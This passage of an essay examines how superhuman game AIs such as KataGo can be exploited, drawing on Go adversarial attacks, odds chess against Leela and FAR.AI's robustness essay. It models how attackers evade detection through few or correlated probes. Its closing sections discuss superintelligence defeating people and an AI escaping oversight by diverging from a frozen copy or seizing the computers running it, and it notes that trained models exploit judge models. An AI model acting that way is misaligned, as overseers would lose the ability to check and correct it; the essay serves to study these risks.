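If q is 1%, an attacker who needs 459 attempts has about a 1% chance of making them all undetected. But the Norwegian traders needed only a few trades to work out Timber Hill's pricing rule, and at the same q, five probes would go unnoticed 95% of the time. Detection is therefore a poor defence against exploits that take only a handful of trials, though it works well against those that take thousands.

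These figures depend heavily on assuming that detections are independent. Suppose the agent either catches this kind of probe 2% of the time or can't recognise it at all, and the two are equally likely. The average detection rate is still 1%, but the chance of making 1,000 probes unnoticed rises from 0.004% to about 50%. This is realistic because an agent that misjudges a situation, as KataGo did when it rated its position as winning almost until it lost, may also fail to see why anyone would keep creating that situation.

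The calculation does not apply to an attacker with a private copy of the agent. The attacker can probe the copy a million times without alerting the agent in use, which cannot notice anything until the attacker uses the finished exploit.

The calculation also assumes that the agent fixes the flaw once it notices a probe. Suppose each probe has a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw and a 1% chance of alerting the agent. An attacker who keeps probing until the agent notices has about a 9% chance of finding the flaw. If the agent bans each attacker it notices but doesn't fix the flaw, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of 50 attackers working separately will find it.

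Even a vigilant agent has to tell probes from ordinary behaviour. If it deals with a million customers a day and wrongly suspects 0.1% of them, it gets 1,000 false alarms. An attacker who makes 100 probes a day adds about one genuine alarm. Greater intelligence should help the agent tell genuine alarms from false ones, but an attacker can make each probe look more like an ordinary request.

### Avoiding a flaw, or finding it first

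An agent can avoid situations that expose a flaw without understanding the flaw. A negotiator who suspects they are bad at judging complicated contracts can insist on simple ones. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper made fewer bad deals once it had to research a product before quoting a price, although it was still easy to trick in other ways.

But an agent can avoid a situation only if it knows the situation is risky and is free to decline it. KataGo met neither condition. Wu says in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a notable fight over a large ring comes up only every few years in top professional games. Fights that rare would hardly show up in a program's record. A Go player also can't refuse to let an opponent place stones.

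A stronger agent could also attack itself before anyone else does. Suppose it has 20 flaws, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has an 88% chance of finding at least one. If the agent first searches itself and has a 95% chance of removing each flaw, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%.

If the agent had many more flaws, say 2,000, the same search would leave about 100, and the attacker would almost certainly find one. In 2023, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raised the question of whether KataGo had one or two bugs or a "huge field of miscalibrations". The failed repairs since then suggest that it has many flaws, at least in fights over rings. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to miss the flaws that attackers find than other flaws. Attackers would do better if they thought in ways that the agent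 didn't.

### Losing a little and still winning

A stronger agent may come out far ahead even if a weaker agent finds a flaw that the stronger one never fixes. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that the leading chess program wins even though it does not understand every position better than every human. Its rating of about 3,700 is more than 800 points above the highest any person has reached, which implies odds of roughly 100 to 1 in its favor against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. According to the post, an AI could likewise win a struggle for control of the future without surpassing people in every field.

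How much an agent can lose to exploiters and still grow depends on how fast it gains resources elsewhere. Suppose it doubles its resources every year and exploiters take 10% of the total at the end of each year. After ten years it has about 357 times what it started with, compared with 1,024 times without exploitation. A rival whose resources grew by 20% a year would have about six times its starting amount. But if exploiters took 60% each year, the stronger agent would be left with about a tenth of its starting resources.

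*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, similarly tolerates some exploitation. It counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This definition allows for attackers who can permanently trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade. It even allows for attackers who divert most of the AI's resources for a while, as long as the harm isn't permanent and they eventually run out of exploits.

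In some contests, a single loss can decide the outcome. When KataGo loses a large ring of stones, it usually loses the game, however well it has played elsewhere. An exploit is much more dangerous if it can make the agent lose something it can't replace, such as control over its own computers.

### Chess with a piece missing

Chess players traditionally test how much of a disadvantage skill can overcome by "giving odds", where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, now has versions that specialise in this. These bots had played more than a million games on the website Lichess by December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

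The American grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these bots on his home computers. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Nakamura drew a match of very fast games in which the bot started without its queen. At slower speeds he lost heavily to bots missing a knight or a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports a later test in which the bot started without its queen and its opponent without only a knight.

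In this table, a draw counts as half a point. The times show how long each person had for the game, plus the seconds added after every move.

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Time | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 88% of 16 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 68% of 14 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 75% of 59 |
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 71% of 31 |
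| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3 min + 1 s | 41% of 34 |

Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games in the queen-for-knight challenge at that speed. Only Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2,700, finished ahead, and he had a losing record on his first day. Kaufman had offered a $300 prize to the first titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games, and nobody won it for several days.

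The Jerusalem games are better evidence than most online results, because the organisers offered prize money and ruled out cheating. Seventeen people, most aged 12 to 23, played Leela, which started each game without a rook. They won five games, drew eight and lost 18, although Leela played at blitz speed and up to a dozen games at once. Nobody won with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97%, and some people lost with scores above 90%. Leela would complicate the position until its opponent overlooked something, then win as the opponent made further small errors.

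Longer thinking time helped people a lot. Without its rook, the bot performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 in the slower games in Jerusalem. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, an international master rated about 2,400 would score evenly against the bot without its rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 would score evenly if it gave up only a knight. So a large gap in skill can make up for a missing rook, but the size of the gap depends on how long the weaker side has to think.

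*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots results by rating and handicap, and suggests that online figures exaggerate the bots' strength. People who start winning often stop or take a smaller advantage, while those who are losing keep trying. Many players also copy the bot's fast pace, and a commenter adds that people may resign too early because the games don't affect their ratings.

The people who beat Leela usually do so by trading pieces. Each trade leaves Leela fewer ways to complicate the game and makes the human's extra rook or knight count for more. One commenter who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat the bot after around nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Once few pieces remained, the commenter could check every reply the bot might make. A weaker agent with a material advantage can therefore do better by reducing the available options until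 its opponent's extra skill makes little difference.

### Why a handicap isn't an exploit

An agent can use its skill to make up for a disadvantage it detects, but may do nothing about one it doesn't detect. When Leela starts without a rook, the fault is in its position, not in how it plays. It has also been trained for such positions, so it tries to recover by avoiding exchanges, setting problems and waiting for mistakes. KataGo made no such effort when its ring was in danger, because it evaluated the ring as safe.

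Pelrine beat a Go program that started with nine extra stones. That advantage should have decided the game in the program's favour, but it didn't make up for one exploitable mistake. Odds chess is therefore good evidence that a much stronger player can absorb a one-off loss, but weak evidence that it can survive an exploit.

The odds bots can themselves be exploited in a small way. Lichess explains that they constantly play to exploit humans, even with objectively worse moves, and that this makes them exploitable too. Leela plays as if its opponent is strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when it is still far behind, it will often repeat moves and accept a draw, even against someone it would probably beat. In Jerusalem, weaker players took these draws while stronger ones played on, and the bot's performance was about 100 points better against titled players than overall. A draw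 earns the player half a point, but nobody could win the queen-for-knight prize this way because it required a winning record.

Repeated trials helped here too. A player with a blitz rating of about 2,470 reports playing about 70 games against the bot, which started without its queen, before scoring more than half the points. Xiong said that many very fast games against the same kind of bot had prepared him for his match. Leela learned from a model of average human play and doesn't adjust to individuals, but *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that it could study a person's past games and predict their particular mistakes. That would reduce the advantage players gain from practice.

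### The case that AI systems are exploitable by default

FAR.AI, which took part in the research on KataGo, thinks advanced AI systems will probably remain exploitable. As of March 2023, it knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. In its essay, it divided defences into those that attackers had broken and those that nobody had seriously tried to break.

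The longest record comes from programs that recognise images. In 2013, researchers described how tiny changes to a picture could make such a program misidentify it, and a decade of work only partly solved the problem. One of the best methods, DensePure, could guarantee the right answer on 77.8% of test images against very small changes, when the best ordinary program was right on 91% of unaltered images. Against changes three times as large, still invisible to people, DensePure's figure fell to 54.6%, below the 62% that AlexNet, a program from 2012, had scored on unaltered images.

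FAR.AI calls the loss in ordinary performance a "robustness tax". DensePure classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, a level less robust programs had reached four years earlier. Tseng and colleagues' most thoroughly repaired version of KataGo also lost some of its ordinary strength. If developers compete on average performance, they have a reason not to accept this loss, and the most capable systems at any time may be among the more vulnerable.

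Exploitation can start long before the attacker is capable. Developers often train one AI on scores from a second AI that judges its work. The first may have almost no skill at the start, but it gets scores on a huge number of attempts, so it can find the judge's mistakes by trial and error. FAR.AI notes that such judges have given high scores to gibberish. People can correct the judge during training, but only if they notice the exploit in time.

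The essay also gives reasons for hope. Greater capability often improves robustness, and training on more data makes image programs harder to fool. Current systems may be vulnerable mostly because they are incompetent in ways their good average results hide. More advanced AI might help researchers find better defences, and an economy that ran on AI would have a strong reason to pay for them.

Cryptography is an encouraging precedent. For centuries codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers, but the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study ever since. In rough personal estimates from 2023, FAR.AI put the chance that robustness will eventually be solved at 65% (20% before AI transforms society and 45% afterwards) and the chance that it never will be at 35%.

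The pessimistic outcome depends on attack and defence continuing to improve together. According to the essay, it would be surprising if systems built in 2040 fell to attacks from 2020, but they might well fall to attacks invented in between. This helps a weaker agent only if it can obtain the new attacks. People could do so by using their own AI systems, in which case the relevant gap is between the stronger agent and the attacker's best tools.

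### Competence and the work needed to cause a failure

*The Hawk Effect* (2026) argues that a single number can't describe a deployed system's intelligence. Its title refers to the collapse of superhuman game-playing programs against an adversary trained specifically to beat them. The paper describes this as a structural risk for any system with limited capacity whose attackers can adapt, which means the next repair is unlikely to eliminate it.

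The paper proposes measuring at least two things. The first is competence, or how well a system performs the standard tasks of its domain. This measure is inspired by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who helped develop a definition of intelligence based on performance across many environments. The second is how much work an adaptive attacker has to do before the system fails. The paper calls its first concrete version of this second measure the Adversarial Work Criterion.

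Exploitability doesn't measure how hard it is to find a best response. Two programs may both lose every game to a best response, but if finding that response takes an hour against the first and a century against the second, the second is far safer from weak opponents.

The Go repairs made KataGo harder to exploit but somewhat weaker in ordinary play, so a measure of average skill alone would show them as a decline. Over nine rounds of repair, the compute needed to train an adversary that could win most games at 4,096 visits rose from about 10% of KataGo's own training compute to 26%.

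However, the work needed to exploit a system is hard to treat as a fixed property of that system, because it depends on what the attacker already knows. Finding the ring attack took months of computation, but Pelrine adapted it to another program, Leela Zero, after a few games. Because reusing an attack can take almost no work, a measure for agents that face many opponents would need to include both the work of finding an attack and the work of reusing it.

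*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives a reason to doubt that even two scores, one for competence and one for work, are enough. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that any single scale for this is arbitrary. AI systems can combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, even within one domain. If so, a system's competence score depends on which tasks the testers choose, and its work score depends on which attacks they try. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for example, found that a larger language model took much more work to attack by one method than by another.

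### What Go implies about superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win any conflict with people decisively. Yudkowsky's idea of relative efficiency provides one answer to the Go result, because KataGo could not follow its opponents' reasoning and so was never efficient relative to them. The Stockfish argument provides another answer that doesn't require efficiency, because a system can have blind spots that people see clearly and still win nearly every time.

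Each answer has a weakness. FAR.AI points out that general intelligence hasn't made people robust. Humans evolved among others who tried to deceive them, yet some cult members have given up their possessions, their freedom and even their lives. This is evidence that the ability to follow an opponent's reasoning isn't enough to prevent exploitation, though the people who manipulate cult members are not obviously less capable than their victims. Stockfish's record comes mostly from games against opponents who were trying to play good chess, and KataGo's record against opponents trying to play good Go was superb too.

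Casper told Scientific American that the failed Go repairs were some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models reliably behave as intended. His claim is about today's training methods and applies less to a system that could redesign itself. In its essay, FAR.AI accepts that a well-intentioned AI with exploitable flaws might not be dangerous if it could improve itself enough to remove them. It also accepts that one AI could gain a large enough lead to defend itself against every less capable attacker.

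Much of the remaining disagreement is about access. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined someone who beats Carlsen after questioning a perfect simulation of him millions of times, and thought it borderline whether this really counted as beating him. Developers who keep a frozen copy of an AI system have this kind of access, however far its abilities exceed theirs. They would lose much of the advantage if the system in use learned enough to stop behaving like the copy, or if it took control of the computers running the copy.
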